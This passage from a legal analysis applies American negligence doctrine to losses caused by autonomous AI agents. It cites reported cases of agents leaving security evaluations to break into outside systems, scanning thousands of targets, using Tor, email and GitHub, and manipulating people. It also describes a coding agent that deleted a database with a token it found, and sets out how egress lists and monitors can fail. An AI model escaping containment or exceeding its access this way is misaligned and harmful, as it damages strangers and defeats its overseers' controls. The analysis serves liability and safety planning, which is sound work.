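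Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with two cases. In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamer's propeller, and the US Supreme Court denied compensation to the people who had hired the steamer and could not use it during the repair. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), accountants prepared a careless audit report, and a lender lost money by relying on it. Cardozo ruled for the accountants, warning of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." A Pennsylvania case, *Aikens v. Baltimore and Ohio Railroad Co.* (1985), shows what he was worried about. A derailment damaged a factory, production fell, and workers sued the railroad for lost wages. The court rejected their claim. If the workers could recover, so could the factory's suppliers, and then the suppliers' suppliers.

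The wholesaler's best argument is that the overwritten orders were damaged property. American courts disagree on whether data counts as property for this purpose. If it does, the wholesaler can probably recover the cost of rebuilding its records and much of the investigators' bill. If it does not, the rule could bar recovery of the entire $60,000. A repair garage that lost a week's work because the wholesaler could not ship parts would probably lose its claim either way, like the factory workers.

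A victim has a weaker claim if the agent only read its files. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters a stranger's database without changing anything, leaving the owner to pay to investigate and secure the system. Citing the California Supreme Court's *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), he concludes that tort law currently offers no remedy for this. Some of Hugging Face's response, such as replacing credentials and hiring outside investigators, falls into the same category.

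A deployer can therefore cause a stranger considerable expense and owe nothing in negligence. A deployer would be unwise to rely on this, because the rule varies by state and gives no protection if the agent reaches a machine that controls a pump or a hospital ward and someone gets hurt.

### *Dittman* and the Illinois court that disagreed

*Dittman* is the most useful decision for a claimant who has lost only money. Thieves took the names, social security numbers, tax forms and bank details of all 62,000 current and former UPMC employees and used stolen data to file false tax returns. UPMC had required this information as a condition of employment. Two lower courts rejected the employees' negligence claim. The trial judge feared hundreds of thousands of similar lawsuits and saw no generally accepted standard for judging data security.

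The Pennsylvania Supreme Court revived the claim. It held that an employer must take reasonable care of sensitive employee data that it stores on an internet-accessible system. It also held that the economic loss rule bars a negligence claim for purely financial loss only if the duty comes solely from a contract, in which case the claimant has to sue on the contract.

UPMC objected that this would nearly eliminate the rule. The objection has some force, because strangers have no contract with the defendant, so a literal reading would exempt nearly all of their claims. The court avoided that result by distinguishing *Aikens*, where the workers' losses came from dealings with their own employer that the railroad knew nothing about. On this reasoning, a Pennsylvania court could award the wholesaler its full $60,000 and still reject the repair garage's claim.

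*Dittman* could also apply more directly to a deployer if an agent exposed the personal records of the deployer's own staff. But the court ruled on the complaint alone, so it never decided whether UPMC's security had been careless.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2019) describes *Dittman* as the first state supreme court decision to formally recognize this duty. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019), an advocacy group, warned that the decision could become an outlier because intermediate appellate courts in other states had already reasoned against such a duty.

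One of those courts, the Illinois Appellate Court, decided *Cooney v. Chicago Public Schools* (2010), which the trial judge in *Dittman* had found persuasive. A mailing had disclosed the personal information of more than 1,700 former school employees. The court refused to recognize a new common-law duty to safeguard the information because the state legislature had required organizations only to notify people after a disclosure, and the court did not think it should add to that requirement. Pennsylvania had a notification statute too, but its Supreme Court held that a duty to report a breach has no bearing on whether there is a duty to prevent one. Pennsylvania's reading seems better, since a legislature can require notice without meaning to excuse carelessness. *Cooney* also depended on what the Illinois statute required in 2010, so an amendment could undercut it.

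### How much a deployer has to foresee

A deployer that owes a duty will still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. American courts can consider foreseeability three times in one case (Abungu, 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). In most states, the judge considers it when deciding whether the deployer owed a duty. The jury considers it when deciding breach, and again when deciding proximate cause, that is, whether the harm was too remote from the carelessness.

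Breach does not require the exact injury to be foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they created the same dangers. To decide proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. A claim can still fail at this point if the type of harm was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too unexpected, or the victim was outside the foreseeable zone of risk.

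The type of harm usually matters more than how it happened, but each side will describe the type differently. The software company would say that its agent followed an obsolete address, which a cloud provider had reassigned to a business in another state, to an unpatched page, and that nobody would have predicted this. The wholesaler would say that an agent instructed to break into computers broke into the wrong one.

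British judges took the broader view in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. The boy won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Writers on AI liability tend to agree. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that tort law needs targeted refinements for AI instead of a new system. According to Abungu, Herbosch holds that a claim can succeed if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

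The state where the victim sues can matter as much as the description. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question, and Oregon courts effectively presume it. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a judge there could dismiss a claim that would reach a jury in Oregon.

### Two proposals to widen the duty

Abungu wants courts like New York's to stop examining the details of an injury by an autonomous agent when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care. Courts would instead treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what people intended). In Abungu's example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery and the patient dies. At present the developer might get the case dismissed by arguing that nobody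 could have predicted that error. Under the proposal the case would continue, and the jury would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability because they choose designs that perform well but are hard to predict.

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating made the most serious objection in 2008, when they criticized removing foreseeability from duty in general. They argued that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries is unfair and produces no extra care, because people cannot guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that juries would still consider foreseeability later in the case, which seems right. Abungu also suggests that developers might switch to more transparent designs, but this is less convincing, since Abungu accepts that developers often avoid those designs because they are less accurate.

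The proposal covers only developers and only personal injury, so it would not help the wholesaler. But part of its reasoning fits deployers, since the software company chose to leave the model unsupervised even though it did not design it.

Ramakrishnan addresses the losses that Abungu leaves out. If a carelessly developed sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot draws a child into sexualized conversations that cause severe distress, the victim often has no negligence claim, because the law protects against financial and emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. Courts could extend this duty to the agent that enters a database and leaves the database's owner with only the cost of cleaning up. Others in the supply chain might have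 narrower duties, perhaps only to avoid gross negligence or recklessness, and nonprofit safety testers might have none.

*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers some support for this. New York's highest court let victims of an employee's fraud sue the investment bank that had employed him, even though they had lost only money. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known that this employee was a particular risk. The dissent said the economic loss rule excludes exactly this kind of loss.

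Cardozo's fear of indeterminate liability is the main difficulty, and it is more serious for agents than for bankers. One of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets. A duty that covered only conduct resembling crimes and intentional torts would probably exclude the victims' customers and suppliers, but it would not cap the number of direct victims. A large developer might survive a few thousand clean-up bills, but a twenty-person firm would not if courts extended the duty to deployers.

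### Runs that start after the summer of 2026

Courts judge foreseeability by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, so the date of a run matters. In May 2026 a deployer could have argued that there were few published examples of agents leaving a security exercise to attack strangers, though a company that ordered an attack over an open connection would have struggled to argue this even then. The argument became much weaker after the public reports of July and August. Those reports also describe in detail how agents got out. That detail would help a claimant most in a state like New York, where the judge may want to know why this particular harm was foreseeable.

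A small firm cannot excuse itself by saying it hadn't read the reports, because the standard is objective and the incidents were widely covered. But a court could expect a twenty-person company to know that agents get out of test environments without expecting it to know technical details, such as how OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in a package service. An organization that was already running agents in July is in the same position as one that started later, because each new run is a new decision.

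The reports do not change the economic loss rule. A victim that lost only money could recover nothing, even if it proved that any sensible deployer would have foreseen the break-in.

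## Finding out what comparable organizations do

Custom is what others in the same trade ordinarily do, and both sides in the wholesaler's case would want to use it. The dental-software company would try to show that firms like it let agents run over the weekend with an open connection, while the wholesaler would try to show that careful firms close it first. Both would find this hard, because hardly anyone has recorded what small organizations do with AI agents.

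### How a party proves a custom

The side that relies on a custom has to prove it. Canada's Supreme Court said in *Waldick v. Malcolm* (1991) that judges should accept a custom without evidence only in the rarest and most obvious cases (quoted in Alexi's *Evidence of general practice in tort law*).

An Iowa case, *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School* (2017), shows what the proof looks like. A foul ball fractured the skull of a visiting baseball player, Spencer Ludman, as he stood in an unfenced opening of the dugout. The school offered testimony from an architect who knew the dugouts at the nine other schools in its athletic conference. Eight had openings at the front, and seven of those had two openings, like the defendant's. The trial judge excluded this evidence, comparing it to a speeding driver's excuse that everyone else was speeding too, and the jury found for Ludman. The Iowa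 Supreme Court rejected the comparison because a speed limit is set by statute and no statute governed dugouts. It ordered a new trial, partly because the judge had excluded the evidence.

The architect could testify because he had factual knowledge of the dugouts and did not need to give an opinion on whether they were safe. Wiggins also quoted the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham on how common a practice must be. Some courts require it to be nearly universal, and Abraham thinks most assume that at least a majority must follow it. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a case about shatterproof glass in shower doors, New York's highest court required only that the practice be well enough defined in the trade that the defendant should have known about it.

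Iowa judges exclude some evidence of custom. In one case, the court did not accept design rules for highway bridges as evidence of how people build bridges on private roads, because the traffic was so different. In *Iverson v. Vint* (1952), the court excluded evidence that people commonly dumped spoiled molasses wherever was convenient, because a habit of taking no precautions suggests negligence. If a judge followed *Iverson*, the dental-software company might not be allowed to tell the jury that most small firms leave attacking agents unattended on an open connection, even if that were true.

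### What custom proves

Under section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law, following the custom of the community, or of others in like circumstances, is evidence that a defendant was not negligent. Departing from that custom in a way that increases the risk is evidence of negligence. The jury can decide otherwise in either case, and Kritchevsky (2018), in *What Does Law Have to Do With It?*, adds that it may disregard evidence of custom altogether. Some states include the rule in their jury instructions. Under New Mexico's instruction, published on NMOneSource, compliance with industry customs or standards is evidence of ordinary care but is not conclusive.

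Evidence that an organization departed from custom is usually more powerful than evidence that it conformed. Clarence Morris explained why in a 1942 article that Kritchevsky quotes: "Conformity evidence only raises questions, but sub-conformity evidence tends to answer questions." Suppose the dental-software company proves that nobody in its trade uses a default-deny list. The jury would wonder whether such lists are practical and whether the company could have known about them. It would also realize that a verdict for the wholesaler would condemn the whole trade. But the whole trade might be careless, as the next section discusses.

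If the wholesaler proves that most comparable firms do use such a list, the jury can infer that the list works, that firms like the defendant can afford it, and that the defendant either failed to learn about it or ignored it. A verdict for the wholesaler would also require little change from anyone else.

A defendant that departed from custom can still argue that the custom is foolish, that the reasons for it did not apply, or that the defendant dealt with the danger in another way. For example, a firm with no list of permitted addresses might win if a programmer had approved every new address before the agent could contact it.

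### Practice, written standards, company rules and government advice

Lawyers and businesspeople use "industry standard" for several things that carry different weight in court. One is practice, meaning what organizations actually do, which can differ sharply from what a standards body recommends. In *Ludman*, a written standard from 2000 recommended fencing the whole opening of a below-ground dugout, but most schools in the conference had left gaps. On retrial, the jury could weigh the written standard, which helped the player, against the practice, which helped the school.

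According to the Restatement, a private standard counts as custom only if the evidence shows that it is equivalent to a custom. For decades, most American courts kept private safety codes from juries because they regarded them as the untested opinions of whoever wrote them. Kritchevsky traces the change to the 1960s and cites *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), in which the New Jersey Supreme Court admitted safety manuals because they expressed a consensus in a significant part of the industry. A standard for AI agents is weaker evidence of such a consensus if a committee drafted it before most firms had run an agent.

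An organization's own rules are riskier evidence, because a jury could punish a firm for aiming higher than the law requires. Under the Restatement, the judge decides in each case whether the jury should hear about them, and courts are divided. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026) warns that claimants can present a company's statements about best practice as a duty it imposed on itself and then failed to meet. It still recommends having a policy, as long as the policy is realistic and the company follows it. If the dental-software company had copied a policy promising that an engineer watches every agent run, the wholesaler's lawyer would show the jury that promise, along with the log that nobody read until Monday, as evidence that the company had broken it.

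An organization's usual practice can also count against it. AISI used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the one that went wrong, so it could hardly argue that such controls were impractical.

The US standards agency NIST and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries have published guidance relevant to AI agents. Ignoring a government recommendation is not automatically negligent, though breaking a safety statute often is. Published advice helps a claimant prove that a precaution was known, but to prove a custom, the claimant must also show that organizations follow the advice.

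### What courts have done with technology standards

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) looks at how these distinctions work in real cases. Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions that mentioned industry or technical standards in connection with liability, and kept 107 that discussed standards in a relevant way. Many are about physical products such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets. Hurwitz and Lu say the sample is not comprehensive and is too small for statistical analysis, so they describe patterns without calculating success rates.

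Another reason for caution is that the authors gave their case summaries and outlines to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and drafted the findings for them to revise. At least one footnote in the published article merges two unrelated cases. Anyone relying on a particular case should read the decision itself, but the overall pattern fits the Restatement and is probably sound.

Defendants almost never win just because they followed a standard, and claimants rarely win just because the defendant violated one. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a federal court treated a private electrical code and the company's own standards only as evidence. It gave much more weight to the company's violation of a condition in a government permit, because the permit had legal force. Compliance came closer to a complete defense only where a legislature or regulator had given the standard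 that effect.

Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often the parties fought over whether the jury should hear about a standard at all. Judges considered whom the standard addressed and when it was published. In one forklift case, a regulation about training was a poor guide to whether the operator had been careless, because it was written for employers. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), the court let an expert use a later standard to show that a safer design had been possible. By this reasoning, guidance published in the fall of 2026 would not prove what a deployer should have known that May, but it might help show that a default-deny list was feasible then.

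Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to reach juries mainly as evidence, through expert witnesses. Custom is persuasive because it reflects accumulated experience, but organizations are writing AI standards before there is much of it. The existing documents are also general. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how a company should manage AI risks overall. An expert could use either one to explain what a competent process looks like, but not to show whether an agent's sandbox should have had an open connection. Courts sometimes let an expert use an equivalent standard when none fits exactly, so ordinary cybersecurity standards about firewalls and passwords may matter more for a small deployer than AI standards do.

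Other writers give standards a larger role. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary frameworks such as NIST's already carry legal force through tort law. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because strong evidence of negligence is not conclusive. Van der Merwe and colleagues are also referring to standards that most of an industry follows, and it is hard to name one for organizations that deploy agents.

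### Choosing whom to compare

The Restatement's phrase "others in like circumstances" leaves open which group's customs are the right comparison for a twenty-person company whose agent spent a weekend attacking software. The parties could reasonably propose frontier laboratories, security testing firms or other small businesses.

*Frontier laboratories* look like the toughest comparison, because the dental-software company took none of the main precautions that Anthropic now asks of its outside testers. But Anthropic published that list in August 2026, and incidents in the preceding months show that laboratories had not been taking all of these precautions themselves. If the company's run took place in May, a jury might judge it less harshly against what laboratories were doing then than against what they later recommended.

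It may also be hard to find a witness who knows what the laboratories do. Kierans and colleagues describe the laboratories' safety practices as highly opaque, although the incident reports published since July have helped. The company could also argue that laboratories aren't comparable to a small firm because they repeatedly test unreleased models with the safeguards off.

The wholesaler would do best to compare the company with *security testing firms*, which do for a living what the company did that weekend. Human penetration testers, whom clients hire to break into their systems, normally agree on a written list of target addresses before they start. Compared with that practice, the company's failure to check an address it had given up two years earlier looks serious, and checking would have taken minutes. The company would reply that it sells appointment software and employs no security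 specialists. That reply is weak if the standard of care depends on the activity, as it does for Choi's hobbyist modeler.

The company would choose to be compared with *other small businesses*. If most of them leave their agents on an open connection, it did what its peers do. But most small firms with agents probably use them to answer emails, write code or summarize documents. An agent that drafts invoices is much less dangerous to a parts wholesaler than one told to find every weakness it can. The company could narrow the group to small firms that run attacking agents, though nobody seems to have counted those firms or studied their precautions.

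The dental-software company is probably best compared with organizations of any size that tell an agent to attack software, because the danger to strangers depends on the agent's instructions and what it can reach, not on the firm's size. Size may still affect which precautions a firm can afford. A florist whose hosted agent answers customers' emails is best compared with other small businesses that use similar agents, not with penetration testers. PocketOS belongs with small software firms whose coding agents can reach live customer data.

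### What surveys show about current practice

Many surveys cover AI agent security, but few report results by company size. The most relevant figures come from *The agent security gap*, a survey report that circulates as an anonymous repost with no clear original publisher. It reports that 35% of companies with 101 to 1,000 employees run their high-risk agents in a sandbox, compared with 20% of larger companies. The higher rate among smaller companies is surprising, and the figures need confirmation from a source with a known author. Even these smaller companies are at least five times the size of the dental-software company. No comparable figure seems to exist for firms with 100 employees or fewer.

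If the 35% figure is right, the wholesaler could not prove that sandboxing is customary, at least in a court that requires a majority. The company could point to the other 65%, though it would face the *Iverson* problem if those companies take no equivalent precaution.

More organizations have rules limiting credentials, though not all enforce them consistently. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 54.5% of organizations require each agent to have its own identity and enforce the rule. Another 32.2% have the rule but enforce it inconsistently. A claimant could cite the roughly 87% that have the rule, while a defendant could cite only the 54.5% that enforce it. A separate identity makes it easier to trace what an agent did and to cut off its access, but it would not have helped the wholesaler, because the dental-software company's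 agent entered through somebody else's unpatched page.

Limits on what an agent may access seem to be less consistent. Security Point Break (2026) describes a January 2026 online survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which only 22% said their organizations apply access controls to agents very consistently. Nearly three-quarters said agents often get more access than they need. PocketOS's agent also had more access than it needed, so the company's founder could say that his firm was typical.

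Logging appears to be common, but organizations often have little else. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, which seems to describe the same survey, reports that 39% rely only on logs and after-the-fact monitoring for sensitive agent actions. The dental-software company would be in that 39%. Logs are less useful when nobody can tell who did what, and 68% of respondents could not very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

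Other surveys give a similar picture but fewer usable numbers:

- Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* surveyed more than 300 security executives. Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were or what they could access.
- Zenity's *Enterprise AI Security Report* (2026) presents a survey of 445 IT and security professionals, run with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It found that organizations detect and respond to incidents much more slowly than most security teams would accept.
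- Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the identity-software company Strata, found that many organizations rely on static credentials, which stay valid until someone changes them.

Okta, Zenity and Strata all sell products for controlling agents or their access, so they benefit when customers think current practice is poor. A bigger problem for this purpose is that most of these surveys were of IT and security professionals, and nobody at the dental-software company would have been an obvious person to survey. The figures also describe agents in general, and none measures egress control or separates out agents told to attack.

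This evidence is too limited to show that small deployers have a settled custom of either taking or omitting any of the main precautions. Each side would probably have to find a witness who knows a handful of comparable organizations well and can describe what each one does, as the school did in *Ludman*.

### Default settings and insurance

A small firm with no security staff will often run an agent with its default settings. If a popular tool leaves the internet connection open by default, thousands of firms may do the same without thinking about it. Counting those firms could make the practice look like a custom. But courts value custom because it reflects the experience and judgment of many people, and a default may reflect only one vendor's decision. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's customers had no deletion delay whenever their agents used its programming interface, but that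 hardly shows that they had considered the delay and judged it unnecessary.

A safe default is stronger evidence, particularly against a firm that turned it off. The default shows that the precaution existed and imposed almost no burden, and switching it off usually shows that the firm knew about it. If the dental-software company had disabled a firewall that came with its agent, the wholesaler would hardly need a survey.

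Insurers could eventually create customs by refusing to cover firms that lack certain controls. Cyber insurers already ask applicants about controls such as backups and multi-factor login. They do not yet seem to have agreed on what to ask about AI agents, and Hurwitz and Lu note that AI still lacks a mature system of insurers and certifiers. AI insurance exists but is hard to get, according to Corey Gray and Jon Mills ("AI Insurance Exists. Getting It Is the Hard Part," Corporate Compliance Insights, April 2026).

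Some insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording in January 2026 that excludes generative AI claims from general liability policies. An exclusion like this gives a firm a strong reason to check its coverage before it starts an agent, but it doesn't show which precautions to take. A policy condition requiring a default-deny list would be far more informative, because it would show that people who price risk consider the list practical and worth having.

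Even then, the wholesaler might not be able to show the jury the company's own insurance policy. American evidence rules generally bar a party from using the fact that a defendant was or was not insured to prove negligence. An expert might still be able to testify that insurers across the market require the control, which would be evidence of what the trade does.

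## Deciding when common practice is not careful enough

Suppose the dental-software company's witness convinced the jury that nearly every small firm with an attacking agent leaves it unattended all weekend on an open connection. The company could still lose, because a whole trade can be careless. American lawyers usually cite Learned Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) for this. Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, held a tugboat company liable for sending out two tugs without working radios, although he thought most tug owners did not supply them.

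### Two tugs and a weather forecast

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three coal barges. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. By noon the next day both were in a gale off Atlantic City. The last barge behind each tug leaked, its pumps failed, and it sank on March 10, after its crew had left.

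A government station at Arlington, Virginia, broadcast a forecast every morning and evening. On March 8 the morning forecast predicted increasing easterly winds, and the evening one predicted that they would become "fresh to strong." According to Judge Coxe's trial opinion, *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, four other tugs, each with three loaded barges, set out the same afternoon as the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, and all four took shelter at the breakwater. The three of their captains who testified had all received forecasts by radio. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their personal radios, one of which was homemade, and neither worked properly. The *Montrose*'s captain admitted that he would "certainly" have taken shelter if he had received the same reports.

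One barge had been leaking at least a foot of water a day before it left, and on the other, coal broke through a partition and clogged the pumps. Hand thought sound barges would probably have survived the gale. The tug company still had to pay half the barge owner's loss, because a careful captain does not expose his tow to every storm that a sound barge could survive. Similarly, in most states, the wholesaler's unpatched administration page might reduce the damages, but it probably would not excuse the software company.

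### How the two judges saw the custom

The formal question was whether the tugs were unseaworthy. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, treats this as another way of asking whether their owner had equipped them negligently.

Coxe relied on custom and ruled against the tug company because, in his view, it had fallen below the standard of its own trade. One of the captains had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried radios, and Coxe concluded that radio use was almost universal. Many of these radios belonged to the captains, but he held that the owner had a duty to supply one that worked.

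Hand reached the same result but did not accept that there was a general custom. He wrote that only one company supplied radios to its tugs and that the others relied on their crews. Coxe had counted tugs with a radio on board, while Hand counted owners who provided one. Evidence about AI agents can also depend on what is counted. A survey that asked firms whether they run agents in a sandbox would count the dental-software company, even though its sandbox did nothing to protect strangers.

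The tug company argued that it was not at fault because the trade had not generally adopted radios. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he added that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." He wrote that courts must make the final decision because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

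He did not need to go that far, because some tugs had radios and some did not. He could say that those with radios were right "and the others too slack." Hurwitz and Lu describe the custom in the case as going without radios, but neither judge found that. The narrower ruling is also more useful to the wholesaler. Some organizations already restrict what their agents can reach, so the wholesaler's lawyer would not have to argue that every organization was careless.

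### Why the argument succeeded

Hand did not set out a test, but his reasoning depended on four facts:

- The danger was grave and well known. March gales were common on that coast, and a tug pulling heavy barges strung out over half a mile could hardly maneuver. Hand limited his reasoning to tugs like these and left other vessels aside.
- A cheap and reliable device was already on sale. Neither opinion gives a price, but Hand wrote that an adequate radio cost little and was reasonably reliable if kept in repair. It also gave captains information that they could not get in any other way.
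- The device would have prevented the loss. The captains' own admissions, and the four tugs that took shelter, made this unusually easy to prove.
- Much of the trade had been slow to adopt it, and the tug company offered no good reason for the delay.

The danger depends mainly on what the agent does, so it is similar whichever precaution is being considered. An unfiltered agent ordered to attack software is a grave danger to strangers, and this danger has been well known since the summer of 2026. An agent that answers a florist's email does not pose a comparable danger, just as Hand's reasoning did not cover every boat. The other three conditions depend on the precaution.

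### Default-deny lists

Default-deny egress control is the safeguard most like the radio. Firewalls are much older than AI agents, cloud providers commonly include them with a rented machine, and the dental-software company could have written its list of two allowed addresses in a few minutes. The list would almost certainly have kept the agent from reaching the wholesaler.

A default-deny list, which blocks every address not on it, is less reliable when an allowed address gives the agent a way out. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service they were allowed to use. Many firms would also want to allow GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that an agent could download tools. AISI's most troublesome agent used GitHub to propose malicious code to a real project and leave messages for other agents. A simple list of addresses could not allow downloading while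 blocking posting. A default-deny list is therefore clearly careful enough when an agent needs only a few harmless addresses, but may not be when the agent has to use large public sites.

Nobody has measured how many small deployers use such a list, so the wholesaler could not prove that the trade as a whole has been slow to adopt one. Under Hand's reasoning, it may be enough that some organizations thought the precaution necessary and others could easily have copied them.

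### Disposable machines

A disposable machine is one that a firm creates for a single job and deletes afterward. Cloud providers rent machines by the hour, so the cost is low, and deletion is reliable. In the wholesaler's case, however, the precaution fails because the orders would still have been gone even if the company had deleted its machine on Monday morning.

A fresh machine is more useful against dangers left over from earlier work than against dangers in the files the job needs. PocketOS's agent found a powerful access token in an unrelated file, and a machine holding only the files for that job might not have contained the token. In the wholesaler's case, the dangerous file was part of the software under test, so a fresh machine would have contained it too.

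Automatically deleting a target can cause trouble if the agent is still running. Anthropic's research model scanned thousands of other targets after its own target shut down on schedule. A firm that uses disposable targets should stop the agent when it deletes the target.

### Short-lived credentials

A short-lived credential is a password or token that expires after minutes or hours. If the forgotten token at PocketOS had expired before the agent found it, the agent could not have used it to delete the database. Short-lived credentials would have made no difference to the wholesaler, because the agent in that case did not use any of the software company's credentials to get in.

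The burden of using expiring tokens is uncertain, because a small firm can use them only where its suppliers offer them and may have to change software that expects a permanent token. Expiring tokens can also still give excessive access until they expire. But the evidence that the industry has been slow is stronger for this precaution than for the others, since the Cloud Security Alliance's survey found that many organizations still rely on credentials that never expire automatically. A claimant whose loss began with an old token would have a good case against a firm whose supplier offered a simple alternative.

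### Live monitoring

Live monitoring is the precaution least like a radio, because software that judges an agent's behavior is new and hard to evaluate, whereas Coxe could write that broadcasting was neither new nor untried by 1928. AISI says that purpose-built monitoring "could have" flagged or blocked its agents' behavior sooner. That is a sensible reason to introduce monitoring, but weak evidence that it works. OpenAI gives a more specific estimate, that its monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but the estimate applies to the current version of the software and comes from the company that built it.

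A warning is also useful only if someone acts on it. In 1928 there was good evidence that captains acted on forecasts. At OpenAI, however, on-call staff looked into an alert in June and advised that the run did not need to stop. A claimant would have to prove that somebody would have read the alert, understood it and stopped the agent in time. PocketOS's agent did its damage in about nine seconds, so a person watching the screen would probably have been too late.

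A simple monitor that pauses the agent at every unfamiliar address does nearly the same job as a default-deny list, and a court could reasonably find a firm negligent for having neither. It would be much harder to find a firm negligent for not buying software that flags suspicious agent behavior, at least until someone measures how often such software misses an attack or interrupts legitimate work. The dental-software company could also have gotten some human supervision more cheaply by running the agent on weekdays, while its programmers were at their desks.

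### When an evaluator's common practice went wrong

AISI's incident is a useful test of Hand's reasoning because AISI wrote that open internet access and disabled filters had been "common practice in frontier AI evaluations," though it gave no figures for how many evaluators worked this way. Suppose the statement is accurate, one of the agents had destroyed a stranger's files, and the stranger had sued under American negligence law.

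Open access and disabled filters need to be judged separately. AISI was trying to measure the most that the models could do, which it could not have done with the filters on. A court would probably accept that choice if AISI had made up for it with other precautions. Open access also had a purpose, since the agents needed to download tools and AISI wanted realistic conditions. But AISI could instead have used the network controls that it already used in its other evaluations.

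Network controls would probably have prevented much of the harm. The agents used Tor, email, a file-transfer service and GitHub, and AISI could have blocked most of these without stopping the test. GitHub may be an exception, for the reason already given.

AISI's best defense would have been that it did not know of the danger. It wrote that it had never seen agents try to manipulate real people during a test and had not expected behavior this severe. But the unsanctioned actions began on July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had stopped its hacking tests two days after that disclosure. A claimant could compare Anthropic to the tugs that took shelter, though the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic may already have found signs of trouble in its own records by then.

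Unlike the 1928 case, in which a new device addressed an old danger, AISI already had a precaution available when improved models created a new danger. A claimant's lawyer would certainly read the jury AISI's admission about open access, that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." AISI did not say when it should have reconsidered.

Following a practice that was safe enough with weaker models is poor evidence of care with stronger ones. A small firm may be able to replace an agent's model by changing one line in a settings file, which leaves the old internet access and permissions in place. The firm should check both whenever it changes the model. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and a twenty-person company could adopt the same rule without buying anything.

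### Epstein's defense of custom

As Hemel explains, the legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992) that Hand had misread the facts and taken earlier cases out of context to write "a populist manifesto for the tort law." Epstein relied on the evidence that at least 90% of the tugs had radios. If he is right, the trade had not been slow to adopt radios, and applying custom as the standard would have produced the same verdict.

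William Landes and Richard Posner added the economic argument that tug companies lose business or have to charge less if they are careless with their customers' barges, because barge owners can hire a safer tug. They found it "impossible to understand why the device is not customary in the industry" if a radio costs much less than the losses it prevents. They also observed that later courts citing *The T.J. Hooper* have generally not rejected the custom defense as completely as Hand did.

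This argument is much weaker when the victim is a stranger, as Posner himself said after he became a judge. In *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated*, Posner (1993) considered a barge that had drifted away from a dock and damaged two boats and another dock. In a passage that Hemel quotes, he called Hand's principle "obviously sound" when the people at risk have no actual or potential contract with the industry. The wholesaler was not a customer of the dental-software company and could not have paid it to be more careful, so the market for appointment software would have given the company no reason to protect it.

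Epstein draws a similar line in *The many faces of fault in contract law*, but he would treat the company more harshly. He separates injuries between strangers from injuries between people who had already agreed to deal with each other. For strangers, he would not use negligence. He would generally hold a party liable if its conduct invaded the other's person or property, even if it had been careful. A deployer that cites Epstein to defend common practice would probably still be liable to a stranger under his approach.

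Hemel also argues that custom can be inefficient between companies and their customers. In his example, a tug without a radio has an expected loss of 10. A radio costs 7 and would reduce that loss by either 9 or 1, but nobody knows which, and the two are equally likely. The average saving is 5, so a sensible owner does not buy one. A study costing 2 would show which figure is right, but it is worth only 1 to a single owner, because there is a 50% chance it would reveal a net saving of 2. The study is worth 100 to 100 owners together, but each would prefer someone else to pay for it. The whole trade can therefore go without a worthwhile precaution even though every owner acts rationally.

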